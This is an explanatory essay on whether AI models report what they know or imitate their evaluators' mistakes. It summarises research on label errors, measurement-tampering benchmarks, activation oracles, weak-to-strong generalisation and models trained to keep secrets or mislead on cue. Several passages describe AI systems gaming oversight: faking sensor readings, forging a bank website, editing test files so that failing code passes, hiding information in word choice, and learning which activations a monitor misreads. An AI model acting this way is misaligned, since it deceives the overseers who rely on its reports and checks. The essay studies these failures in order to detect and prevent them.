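Researchers can test whether a network memorised a particular mistake or learned it from other examples. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares how often networks give an example's label when trained with and without that example. If networks give the wrong label only when trained with the example, they have memorised the mistake. If they also give the wrong label when trained without it, they have learned the mistake from other examples.

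The paper applied this test to one set of the CIFAR-10 workers' labels and to artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between categories. Networks learned more human errors than artificial ones without memorising them. But a larger share of the artificial errors had low memorisation scores overall, contrary to what the researchers expected. A low score is hard to interpret by itself, because it can also mean that the network didn't learn the wrong label even when trained on it.

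Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) provide clearer evidence in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They looked for mistakes in the held-out sets of ten popular datasets. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five workers checked each flagged example or, for the largest datasets, each example in a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, including 2,916 of the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They judged most of the errors to be systematic. They also found 54 errors in CIFAR-10's 10,000 test labels, so some of the 240 unanimous verdicts may have been right and the official labels wrong.

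On the mislabelled examples, larger networks agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues write, "This is not traditional overfitting." The networks had trained on other examples, so they had not memorised the wrong test labels. They had learned similar mistakes from the training set and applied them to new images, which raised their ordinary held-out scores.

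The effect was too small to change how models ranked on the existing benchmarks. But if the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer who saw only the original labels could not know this. The search for errors probably also missed some of the most relevant ones, since a model that had learned to copy a mistake would be less likely to flag it.

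### Errors the model already makes

A model can easily predict its own mistakes. This matters for methods that train a model without human labels by rewarding the answers it gives most often across repeated attempts, because the model's own answers then serve as the evaluator.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, studied a model that answered questions about images but often replied "unanswerable" when the image showed the answer. Under one voting method, that reply won in 99.2% of training steps on a dataset of questions from blind people. Only a few steps gave the model any signal to change, and 79.3% of those reinforced "unanswerable".

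SIMIT, the proposed alternative, has the model invent practice questions and set each answer before it creates the picture. An AI judge checked the answers that SIMIT and four other methods encouraged. On questions the model had originally got wrong, the judge found that 85.0% of the answers encouraged by TTRV, one of the voting methods, were wrong, compared with 6.3% for SIMIT. On questions the model had originally got right, the figures were 5.9% for TTRV and 12.8% for SIMIT. SIMIT corrected 14.4% of the model's initial errors and TTRV corrected 9.3%, while each made 2.0% of the initially correct answers wrong.

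Kaya and colleagues attribute part of SIMIT's advantage to where the errors in its training answers fall. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because SIMIT also had far fewer errors overall, about 12% against 33% to 38% for the other methods. TTRV's errors were the most concentrated on questions the model already got wrong, yet it improved the model more than the other three methods did, by 2.07% on average. TTRV encouraged no answer on two thirds of the questions, which may have limited the damage.

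### Where the comparison holds

Early stopping can reduce imitation if a network learns the truth before it learns the errors. Random errors come late because the network has to memorise them one at a time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that networks fit simple functions first, and suggests that this lets a model avoid learning some of its evaluators' mistakes. Some experiments with weak supervisors show this kind of benefit. But agreeing with the user is also a simple rule, and if evaluators like agreement, learning it reduces the loss on many examples at once. Wei and colleagues found that networks learned human errors more readily than artificial ones, which leaves less time to stop training before the errors are learned.

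Developers also have a harder time knowing when to stop training. They normally stop when the held-out error starts to rise, but if the same people labelled the held-out set, learning their mistakes lowers that error. Developers would need some labels from a better source to decide when to stop.

The comparison also holds for tests that are not independent of training. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, worry about systems "overfitting to human approval". They imagine an advanced AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first try it on invented cities and like the designs. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers' approval is better evidence that the designs are good if the system has no model of people, because a system that predicts human approval may have designed for approval instead of for good transport. Similarly, a student's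 exam mark is weaker evidence of his knowledge if he prepared by studying past papers.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers pass every good design and 5% of bad ones. One system uses information about transport but none about reviewers, and half its designs are good. Among its designs that pass, the share that are good rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. Another system correctly predicts which designs will pass and picks from those at random. If only 1% of possible designs are good, then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, of its choices are good. All its choices pass, so the review gives no further information about which ones are good.

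Avoiding models of people does not fully remove the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they can't see. A researcher overfits to a held-out set in the same way, by repeatedly revising a model until it does well on that set. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training directly on approval, because it acts less often.

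They want more practical research on systems that don't model people, but they admit that such systems would be hard to direct towards useful work. Even a transport problem contains information about the people who will travel. Another objection is that people could not easily oversee such a system's reasoning, because it would probably learn about them in the process.

### Goodhart's law and underspecification

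Kumar and Garrabrant classify overfitting to approval as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises for the measure. The law covers ordinary overfitting, where the measure is training error and the goal is low error on fresh examples. It also covers imitating evaluators, where the measure is the evaluator's verdict and the goal is the truth.

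How often a system is wrong depends on whether it can choose what its evaluators judge. A human simulator trained on the thousand fixed labels is wrong about as often as the people who wrote them, 5% of the time. A system that searches for whatever evaluators will approve can be wrong far more often, because the search can lead to the cases they misjudge. In the transport example, reviewers wrongly pass 5% of bad designs, yet 83% of the second system's choices are bad.

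*Underspecification* is a different problem, in which several solutions pass all the available tests but behave differently elsewhere. This makes goal misgeneralisation possible. For example, the direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well. Neither has overfitted, and a better evaluator would have no wrong labels to correct.

In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the conditions available for training are usually a small part of those a model could meet. A held-out set drawn from the same conditions, however large, can't distinguish the translator from the simulator. Developers would have to test on different cases, such as code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and they would need a way to get the right answers without relying on his verdict.

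## Learning from observations instead of human labels

Cameras, thermometers and banks record data whether or not anybody understands what caused it. A model that learns to predict this data has no labeller whose mistakes it could copy. This is a form of *self-supervised learning*, in which the targets come from the data itself. Training hides part of a recording, such as the next frame of a video, and scores the model on how well it predicts that part.

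Language-model pretraining works the same way, except that its recordings are things people wrote. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that training a language model to predict a sentence also makes it more likely to produce that sentence, whereas a person can learn to expect a neighbour's opinions without voicing them. A model that predicts camera images avoids this problem because people don't take a predicted image as an assertion.

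### Cameras and other sensors

When a photograph of a diamond covers the vault's camera, a model that predicts a diamond on screen is correct. The problem arises when someone treats the footage as the answer to "Is the diamond there?" Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes applies to any evaluator, including an instrument, and a capable model can learn to predict the mistake that a covered lens causes.

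Extra sensors protect well against accidents. If three sensors each give a false all-clear in 1% of cases, independently, all three will be wrong together in one case in a million. But this figure doesn't apply to a system that searches for plans that produce an all-clear from all three.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model's internal activity could reveal such plans. One of its four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber change the list, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A language model reads the program and predicts the measurements. The table gives three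 possible cases.

| What happens in the program | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber takes only a piece of glass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond, a hard rock remains, and other code fakes the shine and description | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and only a hard rock remains | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |

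Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. This split represents developers who understand an AI system's simple plans but not its complicated ones. The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted training programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements passed although the diamond was gone. The task was to tell these fake successes from real ones without correct answers for the untrusted part.

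On the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements pass" are true in the same cases, so a classifier can learn either rule. The most successful method looked for traces of failed tampering. When some measurements pass and others fail, as in the table's last row, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to untrusted cases where every measurement passed. Given one real and one fake success from the diamond dataset, the probe ranked them correctly about 93% of the time.

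A probe trained on the true answers did better still. Roger and colleagues describe the gap inconsistently. They write in the results section that no other method came close to this probe on the diamond programs, but in the discussion that some almost matched it. Their other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems with a profit target, and some of these systems planned to forge a bank's website instead of earning the money. Looking for traces of tampering worked best there too, but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories tended to score fake successes higher than real ones.

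The models were small, and none of them had learned to evade the detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tested many detectors on language models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest such methods may be useful when little is at stake.

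Roger and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking a chatbot what really happened would solve some of these datasets, but they expected this to fail once models could learn more from the data than people can. No text on the web pairs the question "Is there a diamond?" with an answer that required superhuman understanding, so the model would tend to report what people think.

Human labels are also needed when somebody wants the answer in words. A model of footage produces only footage, so to find out from it whether the diamond is there, the owner has to connect the word "diamond" to something in the model's computation. In the Python vault, the researchers could do this with a rule, because the diamond is safe exactly when a Diamond object is still in the list. Nobody can write such a rule for a network whose internal concepts differ from people's, so the owner has to teach the connection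 with labelled examples, as with the SmartVault's reporter.

The trusted data also depend on people, because somebody has to decide when the sensors are reliable. This takes far less work than labelling every case, but if that person wrongly trusts a class of situations, every example in that class can be wrong.

### Outcomes that check themselves

Some questions can be answered by observing what happens. For example, a model can forecast whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. If developers score the forecast against that day's weather instead of a meteorologist's opinion, the model does best by giving its actual probability of rain. Developers can also use questions about the past, provided the model hasn't already read the answers.

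Outcomes still reach the training data only through records. A question about inflation usually resolves when a statistics office publishes a figure, so the model learns to predict the published figure, including any predictable errors the office makes. People also write the questions and settle the unclear cases. Many questions never resolve. Nobody will observe whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it, and an undiscovered theft leaves no recorded outcome to score.

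A published forecast can also change what it forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a published forecast of 99% would start a run and raise that chance to 99%. Either forecast would be accurate. The average log loss would be 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, so training on the outcomes of published forecasts would favour the forecast that starts the run.

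Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule out this kind of training. Under their proposal, the effects of a model's published predictions never feed back into the training run that produced the model. Developers may later add them, as ordinary observations, to the data for a new run. They may not choose between versions of a model by how well their published forecasts turned out, since that would create the same pressure more slowly. A forecast q of an event y, given information x, is consistent with its own effects if

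q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the model's probability, and "do" marks publication as an action that can change the future. In the bank example, both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation. Bengio and colleagues propose that a separate program choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

Program tests give results sooner than forecasts do, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to test. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers. If the tests check only that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4, a function that doubles its first input and ignores the second passes both.

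Random tests catch this error quickly but can miss rarer ones. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 tests. A model trained to pass the tests may learn which bugs they miss. If it can edit the test files, it can make the tests pass regardless of what the program does.

Roger and colleagues included a dataset of programs, some of which passed every test but were wrong. None of their methods detected these wrong programs better than the simple baselines did. The ground truth came partly from a fallible evaluator. Most of the problems were AI-generated, and for these the researchers treated GPT-4's own programs as correct, with an estimated error rate below 5%.

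Formal proofs are harder to fake. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules, so persuasive writing doesn't help a proof pass. A model could still exploit a bug in the checker or a badly written statement of what must be proved. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a checker can't detect that this requirement is missing.

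Training on proofs also rewards something narrower than honest reporting. A conjecture may be true even if a checker rejects an attempted proof of it, so a model that considers an unproved conjecture 90% likely gets no label for that estimate. Most questions people care about, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, have no formal statement that anyone could prove. Developers would have to hope that honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to these.

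### Statements as evidence

People's statements can be observations too, if a model treats them as events to explain. It can be a fact that someone wrote "AI will never surpass humans" even if the sentence is false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses this example to introduce *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would estimate how likely claims are to be true instead of predicting what people would say. The system would treat a claim's truth as an unobserved cause of what people write, since the data show only that somebody made the claim.

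Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone has written about it, and pages of a certain kind that discuss it endorse it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One such endorsement raises the claim's probability to 75%, and three independent ones raise it to 96%. If the second and third pages copied the first, the probability stays at 75%. Pages might endorse a popular superstition 90% of the time whether or not it is true. Their endorsements would then leave its probability at 50%, but a model trained to predict the next page would still predict an endorsement.

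Bengio and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation LawZero, describe the design in more detail in a 2026 paper. A preparatory step marks every record either as a direct observation or as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time. Measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as observations, and nearly everything else becomes a communication act. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and a separate variable would represent whether that is true.

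A *Predictor* then learns to assign probabilities to statements, and an *Explainer* suggests unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over the suggested explanations z:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Training penalises disagreement between the two answers. Suppose the Predictor directly estimates a 10% chance that the diamond has been stolen. It also estimates a 30% chance that somebody has tampered with the camera, an 80% chance of theft if there was tampering, and a 2% chance if there wasn't. These figures imply about a 25% chance of theft, so at least one of the Predictor's estimates has to change. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests current language models for this kind of consistency, notes that without it an answer depends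 on how one breaks up the question.

Answers can be consistent without being true, since a model that reported the beliefs of a careful, well-informed person could also pass this check. Something besides the statements also has to fix what "true" means. In the earlier example, a model could swap "true" and "false" throughout, along with the 90% and 30%, and explain the same pages equally well.

Bengio and colleagues expect direct observations to help the model interpret claims as intended. They also rely on the same words being used for a claim and for its truth, so that one interpretation of those words has to fit paraphrases, contradictions, measurements and statements by many authors. An unintended interpretation should fit this evidence worse or take longer to describe. They argue that facts generally cause beliefs, so a model that includes the facts should explain what people write better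 than one that includes only their opinions.

Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will be the dominant explanation for what people say, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing. It is plausible for a chemical property that many laboratories have measured. It is weaker where nobody's opinion depends on the fact. For example, if everyone watching a vault sees the same photograph of a diamond, they will say the diamond is there even if it has been stolen. "Viewers believe the diamond is there" then explains all their statements, and the model has to estimate the probability of a theft from whatever else it has learned about cameras and thieves.

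People still have to decide which records count as direct observations. The 2026 paper lists requirements for this step but gives no finished method. Its mathematics assumes that every recorded observation is true, although the paper allows for rare mistakes in practice. If a jammed wind gauge's reading is recorded as "there was no wind", the old sensor problem returns. The designers could record only that the gauge showed no wind, but then the wind itself would become another unobserved variable.

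In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects an ordinary language model's training text to a camera that observes the world through the internet. To predict what this camera records, a model may need to represent the world and how parts of it end up online. As in Scientist AI, the truth is then one of the causes of the text, but the model produces only more text. A user who wants the truth has to describe a situation in which the camera would probably record it, such as the publication of a careful laboratory report. The model then predicts the text of that report, including its likely mistakes, whereas Scientist AI would give a probability for the claim itself.

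Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals of their own, such as Scientist AI. Their result about clean labels assumes a training method that doesn't favor one model over another when both do equally well in training, so it might not apply to Bengio and colleagues' proposal. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches its minimum only when every probability matches the one that follows from the data and the system's starting assumptions. If such an objective covered unobserved claims, and the words in those claims had their intended meanings, a human simulator would score worse than an honest model. This is a requirement for a future design, and the paper reports no system that meets it. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly dealt with the problem of latent knowledge, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in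 statements.

### A model's own internal states

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about a network's internal values, or *activations*. They usually don't know what these values mean, but they can create situations in which they know part of the answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *LatentQA* by giving a language model an instruction and then asking about the activations it produced.

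In one of their examples, the instruction is to be a pirate and the user asks what colour the sky is. The researchers take the activations from the user's question and insert them into a second copy of the model, called the decoder. They then train the decoder to answer the question "What is the model's goal?" with "To sail the Seven Seas." In part of the data they withhold the activations from the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise just recover the instruction's words from them. The activations from the user's question still contain some information about the instruction, since the model takes earlier words into account when it processes later ones.

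They built 16,732 training examples this way. The decoder then identified hidden instructions 10.8 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4, which saw the user's message and the model's reply. In one test, the model was told to pretend to be Claude Shannon, and its reply mentioned a codebreaker, which would also fit Alan Turing. When asked for the model's most famous discovery, the decoder correctly named information theory.

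OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, sample replies, questions and answers in the training data, partly because the smaller model didn't always follow instructions. The answers therefore describe how a model should behave under an instruction, and they may be wrong about what the smaller model's activations contain.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes/no questions from seven existing datasets and a task that needs no labeller. In that task, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after it. To insert an activation v at a point where the oracle's own activation is h, they add a rescaled copy:

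h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the inserted part the same length as h, so activations of very different sizes can all serve as input.

One test of the oracles used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task where models secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles' training data had included no activations from models with secrets, so the tasks tested generalisation. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only prompts did better.

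An oracle can also succeed by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering as any reader would. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a name. Oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. Their knowledge may have been hard to find in the activations, since the models did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions.

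Oracles often guess wrong, and their answers don't indicate how certain they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and the way the oracle receives activations. They report that this made the oracle substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

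Some newer methods train a network to describe an activation so that another network can reconstruct it from the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes several that start with written descriptions or question-answer pairs and then train on reconstruction. The reconstruction stage doesn't need a correct answer, but the networks could hide information in the choice of words, as they could in a similar proposal from the Alignment Research Center's competition.

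The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers only training with feedback based on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside a network. A direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers differently even when the answers are the same, so their activations should differ somewhere, and feedback based on activations could favour the translator. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work.

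The oracle, however, is scored only on its answers during training. One of its training questions is "Is this statement true?", and the correct answers come from existing datasets of statements that people could check. An oracle could score equally well on those statements by detecting what the other model represents as true or by detecting what it represents people as believing. If developers then rewarded the other model based on the oracle's answers, the oracle would become its evaluator, and the model could earn a higher reward by learning which activations the oracle misreads.

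## Experiments with wrong labels and labels for easy cases only

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a direct test of whether honesty carries over to unchecked questions. Researchers train a model to answer honestly where its supervisors can check the answers, then measure its honesty where they can't. The researchers need the right answers to both sets of questions, but use only the first set in training.

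His main example is a model that has learned to predict English and French text without a large collection of translations. People who speak no French ask it, in English, about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't tell whether it is right about a writer's tone. The model has some information about tone, because tone helps predict what a French writer will say next.

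| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Answers questions accurately | Trained | Trained | ? |

Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone. Since tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano suggested comparing models that were and weren't trained on the same topic. A gap between them would suggest that the model without that training failed to report something it knew.

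He guessed that training on two topics would not produce honest answers on a third, but he had more hope if supervisors also checked that answers were plausible. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't settle whether the writer is angry or sad. Rejecting such answers would leave only models that tell the truth about tone and models that invent convincing answers. A model that already tells the truth on two topics might learn to tell it on the third more easily than it would learn to invent convincing answers. In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a reader replied that rewarding plausible answers would make them much more plausible and only somewhat more correct, in which case the check might hide the problem.

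Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, and had doubts about what it would prove. Pretraining text contains honest explanations of French sentences but few convincing false ones, so a model may easily learn to be honest about French for a reason that doesn't apply to facts nobody knows. He thought a better test would be a model that plays StarCraft and explains its games without having read anything about StarCraft. He also didn't expect systems like GPT-3 to become human simulators. If they answered questions about tone badly, he thought the cause would probably be a more ordinary failure.

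### A small model as the labeller

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

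gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would recover none of it, and one that gave its own best answers would recover nearly all of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

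| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, so they had not become perfect simulators of them. But they did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that a student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor gets 70% of yes/no questions right, a student that is always right will agree with it 70% of the time, so a student that agrees 75% of the time must share some of its wrong answers.

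The student copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. It could not have been memorising examples, so it must have been learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when the student agreed most with the supervisor's held-out labels gave only about a third of that benefit.

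Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This seems to contradict the argument that the incentive to imitate grows with capability. But Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no special practice at predicting small language models, whereas a model trained on human text has a lot of practice at predicting people. So the trend might reverse if the labellers were human.

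They also worried that the students had in effect seen the answers before, since pretraining text contains many questions like those in the language datasets. An experiment with photographs avoids this problem. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled images for a classifier built on DINO, a network trained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2%, which is 41.5% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to the ceiling of 74.9%. The student could therefore recover knowledge that nobody had put into words for it. But people can name what is in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't cover knowledge for which they have no categories.

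Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. It also rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is true, so if the student already tends to predict what people would say, the term will strengthen that tendency.

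Other remedies worked only on some tasks. Training a series of models, each on labels from the slightly smaller model before it, helped with chess but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Training the student first on the conversations without the ratings did help it predict preferences. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on what such students can achieve. It traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to the training objective, and warns against training for too long.

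A classifier could find the correct answer in the students' activations more often than the students gave it. On some of the language datasets, a simple classifier trained on correct labels predicted the right answer from the original model's final activations 72% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, this rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, but extracting them still required correct labels.

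### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied how predictable the errors were while keeping their number the same. In one experiment, both the supervisor and the student were simple classifiers that took as input a language model's activations as it processed science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels, as the theory of random and systematic error predicts.

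In the most extreme version, they ended every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. To imitate the supervisor, the student only had to copy one word. The average share of the gap recovered on these tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, though this varied widely between tasks.

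This is the clearest experimental support for the argument about learnable errors. The labels and the student's knowledge were the same as before, and only the difficulty of imitation had changed. But real evaluators don't write their verdicts into the question, so a model that predicts people well would fall somewhere between the two conditions, and the experiment can't show where.

### Correct labels for easy cases

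Chess puzzles also allow a test with no wrong labels. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, rated below cutoffs between 800 and 1300, then tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2000 or higher.

The models improved on average, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, up to a rating of about 1500. On the hardest puzzles, they did the same as before training or slightly worse. On the language datasets, models generally did better when their training included harder examples, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well.

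The chess models can't have been imitating a labeller's mistakes, because every label was the best move. They had probably learned habits that suit easy puzzles, which is the kind of ordinary failure Christiano expected to appear first. But this failure didn't show in the average score. A developer who could check only the easy puzzles would have seen an improvement and no sign of what happened on the hard ones.

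### Different answers for Alice and Bob

When a student model gives a wrong answer, it may have the right one and not report it, or it may not have it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that make it easier to tell which is the case. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 34 + 25, Alice accepts 59 and Bob accepts 69.

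The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could fit Alice's questions equally well by detecting whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true. These two rules conflict only on Bob's questions, much as the direct translator and the human simulator conflict only when a photograph covers the camera.

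Probes on the middle layers of the networks mostly followed the truth, while probes on the later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

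A model can therefore output a predictable mistake while its activations still distinguish true from false. This is better evidence than the student models provide, because the network demonstrably had both answers. Developers would still need to choose the right layer, and a bad layer may look as good as a good one on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on trusted questions. They chose this rule partly by checking layers against the right answers for Bob, which developers would not have for questions nobody can answer.

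The design also makes the truth easier to find than it might otherwise be. Half of the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers under Alice's name. A model that had learned to predict its labellers from their labels alone would not have had this separate training on correct answers. Bob's mistakes follow short rules, while a person's mistakes can depend on everything that person believes.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed the name that marks when a model will mislead. They trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model replied as if the user were female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The most effective way to uncover the facts was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. Because the researchers had trained the facts into the models, they could recognise a correct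 answer.

### Labels chosen for consistency

*Unsupervised elicitation* avoids copying labellers by using no human labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and three other researchers introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe that learns from the logic of yes and no. It reads the model's activations on each question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". If it gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, its loss is

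loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the question is whether breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A probe that detects truth might give 0.05 to "yes" and 0.95 to "no", while one that detects what superstitious people believe might give 0.95 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no". Both would have a loss of 0.0025, as would a probe that detects falsehood. A few labelled examples can show whether a probe gives higher values to true or false answers, but they can't rule out that it detects popular beliefs that agree with the truth on those examples.

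Mallen and colleagues tested CCS on their quirky models. It recovered 54% of the difference on Bob's hard questions when they trained it on Alice's easy ones. It recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, even though the ability to train on questions nobody can answer should be an advantage of a method without labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply the idea to a whole set of labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

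score = α × Σ log P(labelᵢ | questionᵢ, all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same sum, for example, contradict each other if both are labeled "true". Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every question the same label would score very well.

The search starts from a handful of random labels, typically eight. It then

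1. picks a question and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others,
2. changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions,
3. keeps the result if the score has gone up, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

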